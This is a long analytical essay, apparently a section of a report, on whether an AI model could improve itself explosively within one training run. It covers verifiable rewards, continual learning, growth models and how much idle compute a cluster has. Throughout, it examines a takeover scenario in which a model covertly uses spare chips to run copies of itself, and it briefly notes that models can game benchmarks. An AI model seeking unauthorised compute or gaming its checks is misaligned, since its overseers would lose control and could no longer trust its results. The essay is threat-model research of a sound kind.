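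Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, uses results of this kind to argue against unlimited self-improvement. It is fair to call such improvement impossible, but only when a model learns purely by imitating its own output. Zenil says that external data, tools, reward models or feedback from an environment change the mathematics and require a separate analysis.

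Problems with checkable answers, the basis of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, supply that kind of outside information. A proof checker can confirm a proof that the model couldn't have produced reliably, and a test can confirm that a program works. The attempts that pass are better than the model's usual work, so the model can learn from them. In a position paper cited by Chen and colleagues, Tom Schaul argues that such a closed system could master any skill if it has informative feedback aimed at the right target, broad enough experience, and enough capacity.

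In mathematics and programming, developers can provide the feedback. Elsewhere this is harder, and a checkable answer may not be enough. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel notes that models were slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He explains that a thousand copies of a model can each attempt the same programming task in an identical sandbox, but a shop would soon block a thousand copies that kept trying its checkout. Developers can build replicas of websites, and models that program well could build them too, but nobody can replicate an election or rerun ten years of running a company.

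Companies hope that practice on replayable tasks will produce skill at everything else. Patel calls this an open empirical question. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

For a takeoff during training, the narrower skill may be enough to start. Much AI research happens inside a data centre, a computer can measure whether a new learning rule lowers the error, and a model can repeat the experiment as often as its chips allow. So the data objection is weakest for the task that starts the scenario, where the question becomes whether the model has enough computing power. The model could also learn to pass the check without getting better. Zenil notes that models can game benchmarks and that a proof system can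 formalise the wrong statement.

### Plans that outlast an update

Training doesn't obviously produce a single agent that pursues a plan for hours, which is how stories of a takeoff during training tend to describe the model. In pretraining, the network only predicts the next token, so it has nothing to plan. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is an *episode*, and the training system clears the model's working memory when the episode ends. Thousands of episodes run in parallel, and the training system uses their scores to make a single update to the weights. The next episodes begin with slightly different weights and no record of the earlier ones.

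A plan to look for idle chips could survive in two places. The model could write it in a file that outlives the episode, but sandboxes usually delete such files. The plan could also end up in the weights if the attempts that contained it earned more reward than the others. A plan that doesn't raise the score isn't reinforced, and later updates may erase it. The same weights serve many purposes, so an update that improves one skill can damage others that the training data don't include. Researchers call this loss of old abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

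This makes a long conspiracy by a half-trained model less likely, but it doesn't rule out the scenario. An episode on a hard task may last for hours, and a plan formed at the start only has to last until the episode ends. Copies with the same weights may come up with the same plan in the same situation without communicating. If taking notes raises the score, training will reinforce it. The kind of search in Gwern's story also doesn't require a plan.

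Finished models already work around the problem by writing notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares stored memories to the summaries a model writes when its working memory is full, because in both cases the model compresses what it knows for a later copy of itself. Developers already train models to do this, and the post predicts that it will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Notes can carry a plan across an update to the weights, but they don't make the network better at learning.

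#### Continual learning

*Continual learning* would do that. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* defines it as a setting in which a model keeps updating its behaviour as it receives new observations, without retraining from scratch. Training and use would become one process. At present, developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article by the AI news site Transformer, explains that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database.

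If training never ends, any self-improvement by a working model happens during its training. The model could spend months on it rather than one night on a cluster, and it would have tools, users and perhaps internet access, which a model in pretraining lacks. It could also keep what it learned from one attempt for the next. Changing its architecture would still be difficult, but the problem of lost plans would largely disappear.

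Companies are working on models that improve themselves. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. The Axios article, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, treats this as a form of recursive self-improvement, but a model can learn new facts without getting better at learning.

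Most methods try to protect old knowledge while adding new knowledge. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts them into three groups. Some replay earlier data alongside the new, some limit how far important weights can move, and some add fresh capacity for each new skill. The article also describes Nested Learning, a Google method in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Google's prototype, called Hope, beat a standard network on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says the results don't solve forgetting.

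*Learning, Fast and Slow* also works at two speeds, quickly optimising the text that accompanies each task while slowly changing the weights. On reasoning tasks, the combination needs as few as a third of the samples that reinforcement learning alone does, and it keeps the model closer to its starting point, so the model forgets less and learns the next task more easily.

Opinions differ on how close continual learning is to being fully solved. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that learning in the weights may be nearer than people commonly assume. Baseten (2026), a company that trains and serves models for customers, considers the problem intractable in general-purpose models and expects businesses to turn to narrow ones, which would benefit Baseten. In Patel's debate of September 2026, Millidge said he thought superintelligence would probably exist by 2036, but that if it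 didn't, the most likely technical reason would include a failure to solve continual learning.

Companies also have reasons to leave the problem unsolved. Transformer points out that if a model updated itself after every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. Goodhart adds that companies trust a model with fixed weights because its behaviour stays the same from day to day. But Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving users takes 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power, and says the model learns almost nothing from that work. A company that found a safe way to use that experience would have a strong reason to do so.

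### A different kind of AI

All these objections concern large language models. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of the pessimism about these models, and in 2025 he predicted that they will never become superintelligent. He still expects a very fast takeoff because he thinks a different kind of AI will cause it.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of roughly a hundred million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts with random connections. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has yet worked out what it is.

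If someone builds a brain-like system, Byrnes expects it to need very little computing. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train one to human level from scratch and run it at human speed, and that with enough parallel computing the training would take perhaps two weeks. The system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did, whereas a language model gets human-level knowledge easily by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting a brain-like system to do anything impressive, after which superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He allows that a single training run might take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent, possibly within a week.

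That would be a fast takeoff during training, but the system wouldn't be rewriting itself. It would learn by an algorithm that people wrote, and it would become superhuman because the algorithm is good. Byrnes says that self-improvement could shorten the process a little at the end, after the important part was over. The objections about retraining and data don't apply to his argument because they were aimed at self-rewriting, which his argument doesn't rely on.

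Critics doubt that the brain is simple, since it has around 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one weight of one byte, the weights would fill 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Byrnes can reject that equivalence, but his own figure is also a guess. Critics also note that researchers have tried several alternatives to the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, and the best of them match it but don't clearly beat it. This could mean that all learning algorithms face similar limits, or only that these designs are too much alike. Finally, critics expect that incomplete versions of a powerful new method would already be useful, so progress would be visible for years. Byrnes answers that for that to happen, some obstacle would have to hold the early versions back and then give way slowly, and he can't think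 of one.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, raises a similar uncertainty in Patel's debate. He asks how far the current method, transformers plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learning algorithm that could run on a chip. Byrnes thinks it is very far, but nobody has a way to measure the gap.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) responds to people who say that language models can't become generally intelligent and that the danger is therefore remote. Alexander estimates when a new paradigm might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance that the present paradigm survives another s years is t/(t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so its chance of surviving three more years is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that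 something equally revolutionary arrives within that time. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in about five years.

The rule uses only the age of the present methods, so it can't show whether the next big idea will be the one that leads to general intelligence. Alexander considers the rule too cautious because the field now has far more researchers, and AI systems will soon add to their work. He also expects a new idea to spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up computing power they now have.

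This gives doubters less reason to be reassured by the limits of language models, though Alexander doesn't expect a sudden jump. He thinks laboratories will stay with language models as long as bigger ones keep getting better. If that stops, he expects a few confused months of trying other ideas, after which progress will continue from the same point at about the same rate. Byrnes expects a break in the trend, because a method that needs a thousandth of the computing power doesn't have to continue from where the old one stopped. If Byrnes is right about the algorithm and Alexander about the chips, a company might give its first large run of the new method thousands of times more computing power than human-level ability requires. The run could then pass human level before anyone had studied a weaker version.

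## Mathematical models of how fast self-improvement could go

A takeoff within a single training run needs each gain to bring the next one sooner. Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone applied it to AI. They asked whether research can keep up its pace as the easy discoveries run out. Their standard tool is a growth equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and several groups have since adapted it to AI systems that do AI research. These groups model laboratories and whole industries over months or years, so their results apply most directly to improvement between generations. But we can also use the equation to work out what "compounding" requires and how extreme the numbers must be for a takeoff in one night.

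### Better software against harder ideas

Researchers often measure software quality, A, by the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If that requirement halves, A doubles. For example, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

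In Jones's equation, software improves at the speed

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

- R is research effort, for example the number of equally able researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many hands. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
- φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. At 1, a constant research effort improves the software by the same percentage every year. Below 1, the percentage shrinks because new ideas get harder to find.
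- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1. AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it is trained on.

Now suppose that AI systems take over the research and run on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

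dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). Progress therefore accelerates only if φ + λ is greater than 1. Below that threshold the software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Near the threshold, growth speeds up or slows down only gradually. With φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, the sum is 1.1, and software quality has to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) before its growth rate doubles. With λ = 0.6 instead, the sum is 0.9, and the growth rate halves over the same ten doublings.

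Anywhere above the threshold, the equation produces hyperbolic growth, in which A reaches infinity at a definite date. *From AGI to ASI* traces the application of this idea to self-improving AI back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. It adds that real, finite systems usually slow down long before the infinite point, so their growth curves end up S-shaped. The date is still useful as a measure of how sudden the acceleration would be. If g is the growth rate at the start, the time left is

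1 / [g × (φ + λ − 1)]

Forethought's best guess is that software must double five times before the pace doubles, which corresponds to φ + λ = 1.2. If software quality triples every year at the start, g is about 1.1 per year and the infinite point is about four and a half years away. If AI researchers began by making progress ten times as fast, it would be five and a half months away. They would have to begin at about 2,500 times the original rate to reach it within sixteen hours, the length of Sable's night. So a takeoff could pass the threshold and still be far too slow for the scenario.

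It isn't clear that AI research passes the threshold. Researchers often express the threshold in terms of a return, λ/(1 − φ), which is roughly how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research effort so far. The return is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Tadepalli collects published estimates of the return, with central figures of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and one of the ranges for computer vision runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

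### When ideas have to wait for experiments

In the models so far, research needs only researchers. In practice it also needs compute for experiments, which can limit its speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this objection into the growth equation. They replace R with a combination of research compute, K, and intellectual labour, L, which includes both people and AI systems:

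F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and research starts with one unit of each input, then labour increases 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ = 2, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold, and more labour would raise it further. If σ = 0.5, effort rises only from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of additional labour could raise it above 2.

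With compute fixed, the condition for explosive growth therefore depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1: thinking can replace experiments | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1: thinking needs experiments | φ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could already set off an explosion without AI.

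A σ below 1 still allows a large jump, because the ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. The ceiling of 2 in the example comes from a weight of one half. With σ still at 0.5 but a weight of 0.01, the ceiling is 100. If laboratories now have plenty of chips and too few good researchers, adding many AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal before experiments became the limit.

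#### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If compute and labour can replace each other, a laboratory should respond by using far more compute per researcher. If it needs them in fixed proportions, the ratio should barely move. For a laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible, the equation above implies

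ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of computing. The slope of the line through the data is an estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute easily.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computation. As models grow, researchers may learn less about them from experiments on small networks, so they may need experiments close to the full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each laboratory's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The largest training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour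 is useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. The weakest input is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant ratio would give the same σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong. The second estimate would be especially unreliable, because fixing the ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

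The higher figure is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, with a different calculation of computing prices. The estimate based on near-frontier experiments stays near or below zero in all the paper's checks.

For a model on a fixed cluster, progress depends heavily on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. They treat the factor as constant, so it doesn't affect the threshold. But an AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests would keep raising the factor, and could partly escape the bottleneck without more chips.

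### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They describe AI research as a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Each link in the loop has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one per cent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. With training compute and the number of human researchers held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

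return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

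There is almost no direct evidence about the remaining link, the effect of capability on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how strong this effect would have to be for efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. The 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency would then double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling to take the same time.

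The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic staff have since estimated in a company survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have made research effort roughly nine times as large. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

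The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent per point, so a figure of 9 per cent would exceed it. But research effort may have begun to grow much faster as laboratories run more AI agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

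Tadepalli objects to a different part of the standard model, its assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so each gets less computing power.

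A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli says that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only reflect a patchy set of published estimates. The most important unknown is how quickly efficiency improves. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

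This result contradicts Cunningham and colleagues less than it seems to. They estimate how much AI has helped research recently, while Tadepalli extrapolates past trends to see whether the loop would eventually accelerate. Both also estimate that efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, which puts the return near 1, where small errors change the answer. Neither calculation accounts for the compute bottleneck. Tadepalli leaves out the chips used for training and experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of them could weaken the loop as it speeds up.

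### How long each cycle takes

A loop strong enough to sustain itself may still be slow, because every gain takes time to produce the next one. Suppose a company needs three months to build an improved model, and each model makes training so much more efficient that its successor takes half as long. The cycles last 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, and their sum is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 months

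If the first cycle takes three months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, then in theory any number of cycles finishes within six months. After the tenth cycle, only about four hours of the six months remain, and the eleventh takes about two.

Now suppose the company uses each gain to train a larger model instead of finishing sooner. Every cycle still takes three months, so the company completes only two in six months, though each model may be much better than the last. Companies have tended to make this choice so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation used for training has grown four to five times a year since 2010, even as algorithms have become more efficient.

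The six-month total also depends on each cycle taking half as long as the one before. If each takes 90 per cent as long, the total is 30 months. If part of the cycle can't shrink, such as a test that always takes a day, the company can never complete more than one cycle a day.

For a takeoff to happen overnight, even the first cycle of self-improvement would have to take only hours, when the model hasn't yet gained anything from the process.

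#### A limit set by the delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the delay more generally. It defines a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R_AI = χ × a / h

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and h is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If R_AI is above 1, a small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while below 1 the effect dies away.

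More chips or staff can speed up progress without changing this number, because in the basic version of the model they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a system has begun to amplify its own gains. A system that has just passed 1 may also look ordinary, because the amplification starts slowly.

Let τ (tau) be the delay between a gain in capability and its return as better research. However fast the research goes, the extra gain can't grow at a rate higher than about

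ln(R_AI) / τ

For an overnight takeoff, shortening the delay helps far more than strengthening the feedback. If R_AI is 2, the gain doubles at most once per delay. With the six-month delay used in the paper's main examples, R_AI would have to be about 2^182, a 55-digit number, for the gain to double every day. With a one-day delay, an R_AI of 2 would be enough in principle.

The paper also simulates how long AI would take to go from roughly human-level to superhuman ability. It takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with modest feedback that never pushes R_AI above 1, and a little over five months with the strongest feedback in the paper's main set of examples. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and the paper's values are meant to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. In all the cases with feedback, amplification either never happens or is temporary, because research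 gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current methods. A new method could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a much shorter delay. It says companies can put improved AI systems to work on research "almost immediately", whereas better hardware takes years to manufacture and install. That is true once the improved system exists, but the six-month delay also includes the time needed to build it.

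### From an industry to a single run

Within a training run, changes that don't require a new network take effect fastest, but they may also be the first to run out. Even with a better learning rule, the model needs many training steps before it becomes noticeably more capable. A takeoff would need a kind of change that works quickly, can be applied to the model during training, and leaves plenty of further gains to find.

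Faster code is a good candidate, but its gains are limited. If a training run uses 40 per cent of its chips' peak rate, using those chips better can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit, which they expect to produce "growth spurts". If training has two necessary steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, then cutting that step's computation a thousandfold reduces the total by just under half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other step too.

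A fixed cluster may limit better algorithms as well. Past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, so some of their benefit may have depended on the growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. But they offer another explanation for the past pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. An AI confined to one cluster would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small ones, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

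The growth models are also poorly suited to estimating what happens within hours. Their estimates of research returns come from years of work by thousands of people, during which staff, chips and algorithms all grew together. An AI model in mid-training might do worse than those returns suggest, because it can adopt only changes that suit its existing weights. It might do better for a while if its engineers had left a large, easy improvement unused, but a smooth equation wouldn't predict such a jump. Tadepalli also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. Such judgement would matter more to a model with little time and few chips.

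The equations also assume that AI researchers are already running on chips set aside for them. During a training run, however, the chips that hold the model are busy training it. To do research, the model needs other chips to run copies of itself, and still more to test what the copies propose. The labour and the experiments in the growth equation therefore compete for the same spare compute.

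## How much spare compute a training cluster has, and what it would buy

When a training run is at 40 per cent utilisation, a second program could use very little of the other 60 per cent. Most of the chips that are actually idle are either outside the main run or used for reinforcement learning, where they wait for slow episodes to finish.

### Why 40 per cent utilisation doesn't leave 60 per cent spare

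*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large training run in unusual detail. Meta trained a network of 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each GPU averaged between 380 and 430 trillion operations a second, or 38 to 43 per cent of its advertised peak.

Much of the shortfall comes from waiting within each step, for memory and for other chips. Splitting up the network's layers causes more waiting. Meta divided the layers among 16 groups of chips and passed each batch along them in small pieces, as on an assembly line. The last group can't start until the first piece reaches it, and other groups run out of work before the last piece is finished. As a fraction of the working time, the idle time is

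(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of groups, M is the number of pieces, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers that each group holds. With 16 groups, 16 pieces and, say, four blocks per group, the chips idle for 23 per cent as long as they work. With 32 pieces the figure is 12 per cent. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 without enlarging the batch, each set of chips received a smaller share of it, and utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent.

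A whole training step takes only seconds, so each of these pauses is very short. The chip's memory also stays mostly full of the training run's data. A second program would have to fit its weights into the remaining memory, run for a fraction of a second, and then stop so that training could resume.

A program that borrowed time on the cluster's chips would probably slow the main run too. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through faults, cites a finding that competition from background tasks, together with network problems, slowed the training of language models by about 35 per cent on average. One slow chip can hold up thousands of others, so the run could lose far more computing than the program gained by borrowing time on a few.

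Part of the missing 60 per cent was never available, because chips can't always reach their advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data to make models safer, puts an H100's practical maximum at 794.5 trillion operations a second, compared with an advertised 989 trillion. Its runs, on 128 chips, achieved 56 per cent of the advertised figure but 70 per cent of the practical one. *LLMQ* (2025) found a similar gap on another Nvidia chip, the L40S, which reached only three quarters of its advertised peak on a large matrix multiplication, although some consumer chips slightly exceeded theirs.

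Llama 3's 400 trillion operations a second is about half the chips' practical limit. Perfect software could therefore at most double the speed, rather than increase it by the factor of 2.5 that the advertised peak implies. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, has already found a few speedups of this kind.

### Gaps when a run breaks down

A run also leaves chips idle when something fails. In one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions to Llama 3's training, about one every three hours. Only 47 were planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the rest.

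Even so, the run spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. If interruptions caused all the lost time, the average loss was at most 17 minutes per interruption. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual intervention. A program using the chips during such a gap would have to save its work and exit within minutes, or it would block the restart.

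Earlier runs lost far more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes one that should have taken about 25 days but took about 57, losing 56 per cent of the total to failures. The survey also reports that training Meta's older OPT model on just 992 chips was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks. A company with poor fault-recovery software might still leave thousands of chips idle for hours at a time.

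The Llama 3 cluster had another possible source of spare compute. It contained 24,000 GPUs, and the training run used at most 16,000. The other 8,000 weren't necessarily idle, because Meta's scheduler could assign them to other jobs. But they are closer to what the scenario needs than the pauses within the run, because another program could use them for hours or days.

### Chips that wait for slow episodes

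Reinforcement learning wastes more chip time than pretraining. *Part II* (2025), a report on the ROLL Flash training system, calls the stage in which the model attempts its tasks the *rollout*. In the simplest setup, every attempt must finish before the weights can be updated again.

Most attempts are short, but a few are very long. Suppose 100 machines start together, 99 of them finish in five minutes, and the last takes twenty. The 99 machines wait for fifteen minutes, which wastes 74 per cent of the total machine time. A machine that is still working may also be mostly idle, if all but one of its attempts have ended. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that the two kinds of waste together can account for more than 60 per cent of rollout time.

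The model writes each attempt one token at a time, and the speed of each token depends mainly on how fast the chip can read from its memory. *DORA* (2026) therefore concludes that extra computing power can't shorten the longest attempts. Engineers can't simply discard these attempts, because they are among the most useful for learning.

This spare compute suits the scenario better than any in pretraining, because whole chips stand idle, sometimes for minutes, at the stage where the model already writes and runs code. Each idle chip, or the small group it belongs to, also holds a working copy of the model, so a model that could control these chips could run more copies of itself at once. Training an altered version on them would be harder, because training needs several times as much memory per weight as running the model.

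Engineers want the same idle time and have found several uses for it. BubbleSpec uses the waiting chips to draft answers for the next batch, which speeds up the next rollout. *Laminar* (2025) checks every few seconds for machines running only a few long attempts and moves those attempts onto a small number of machines, which frees the others. ROLL Flash lets the run continue without waiting for the slowest attempts. According to *RollPacker* (2025), the long attempts then come from outdated weights, which often makes the model less accurate, so many developers hesitate to work this way. RollPacker instead groups the tasks likely to run long into a few special rounds, so that most rounds finish quickly.

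None of this has removed all the waste. *History Rhymes* (2025), which monitored each of 64 GPUs training a model with 32 billion weights, reports significant gaps in activity that remained under earlier remedies. One remedy, giving fewer tasks to the machines that have the long ones, recovered only about 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore does leave some compute spare, but the amount depends on the training system, and companies are working to reduce it.

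### How laboratories divide their compute

The rest of the spare compute would come from chips outside the run. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their chips, so outsiders have to use spending and a few leaks to infer how many are idle.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. About $1.8 billion went on running finished models for users. Another $5 billion went on research and development, but only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimate is approximate because it relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended.

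At Epoch's typical price of $2 an hour for an H100, $5 billion buys the equivalent of about 285,000 chips running all year. A final run therefore uses a small part of the pool of chips, most of which do other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

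Denain and Wu add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Researchers wait between runs, jobs fail, and people need time to find out why. The Information similarly describes researchers using many chips at once, then far fewer while they study the results and decide what to do next. If a cluster has a lot of idle time, it is probably during experiments.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, is an extreme case. It had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, and The Information reports, from a person who saw an internal memo, that their utilisation was around 11 per cent. A researcher at a rival company called this very low but said that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40 per cent. If xAI's busy chips had all run at 40 per cent, fewer than 140,000 of them could have done the same work, and more than 360,000 would have been idle. But 11 per cent could equally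 mean that nearly all the chips were busy and working inefficiently. The number is consistent with anything between those extremes.

Companies tend to rent out chips they can't use. SpaceX, which trains Grok in its Colossus data centres, has agreed to rent capacity there to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at least 66 per cent of it on training, research and internal use. The company treats all its compute as one shared resource and says that customers want more than it has. At that rate of spending, leaving 5 per cent idle would waste about $2.5 million a day.

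Companies can now run their own AI agents whenever chips would otherwise be idle. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This leaves fewer chips idle. It also means that AI systems are already doing research work on those clusters with permission, so they don't have to look for spare compute.

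### What five per cent would buy

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each achieving 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, about the rate in Llama 3's training. This size is realistic, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. Suppose too that 5 per cent of the chips are spare. That share is an assumption, so the figures calculated from it here are illustrative.

The whole cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. The spare 5,000 chips perform a twentieth of that. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's, would take about 6 days on the whole cluster and 116 days on the spare chips.

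The larger run in the table is the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and lists as the largest known. Newer models may have used more, but companies have published little about training compute since 2024. The last row is a post-training change that uses 1 per cent as much compute as the larger run. The final column shows the results if better methods cut the compute for each job to a tenth.

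| Job | FLOP | Whole cluster | Spare 5% | Spare 5%, tenfold efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New run the size of GPT-4's | 2 × 10^25 | 6 days | 116 days | 12 days |
| New run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 8 years | 289 days |
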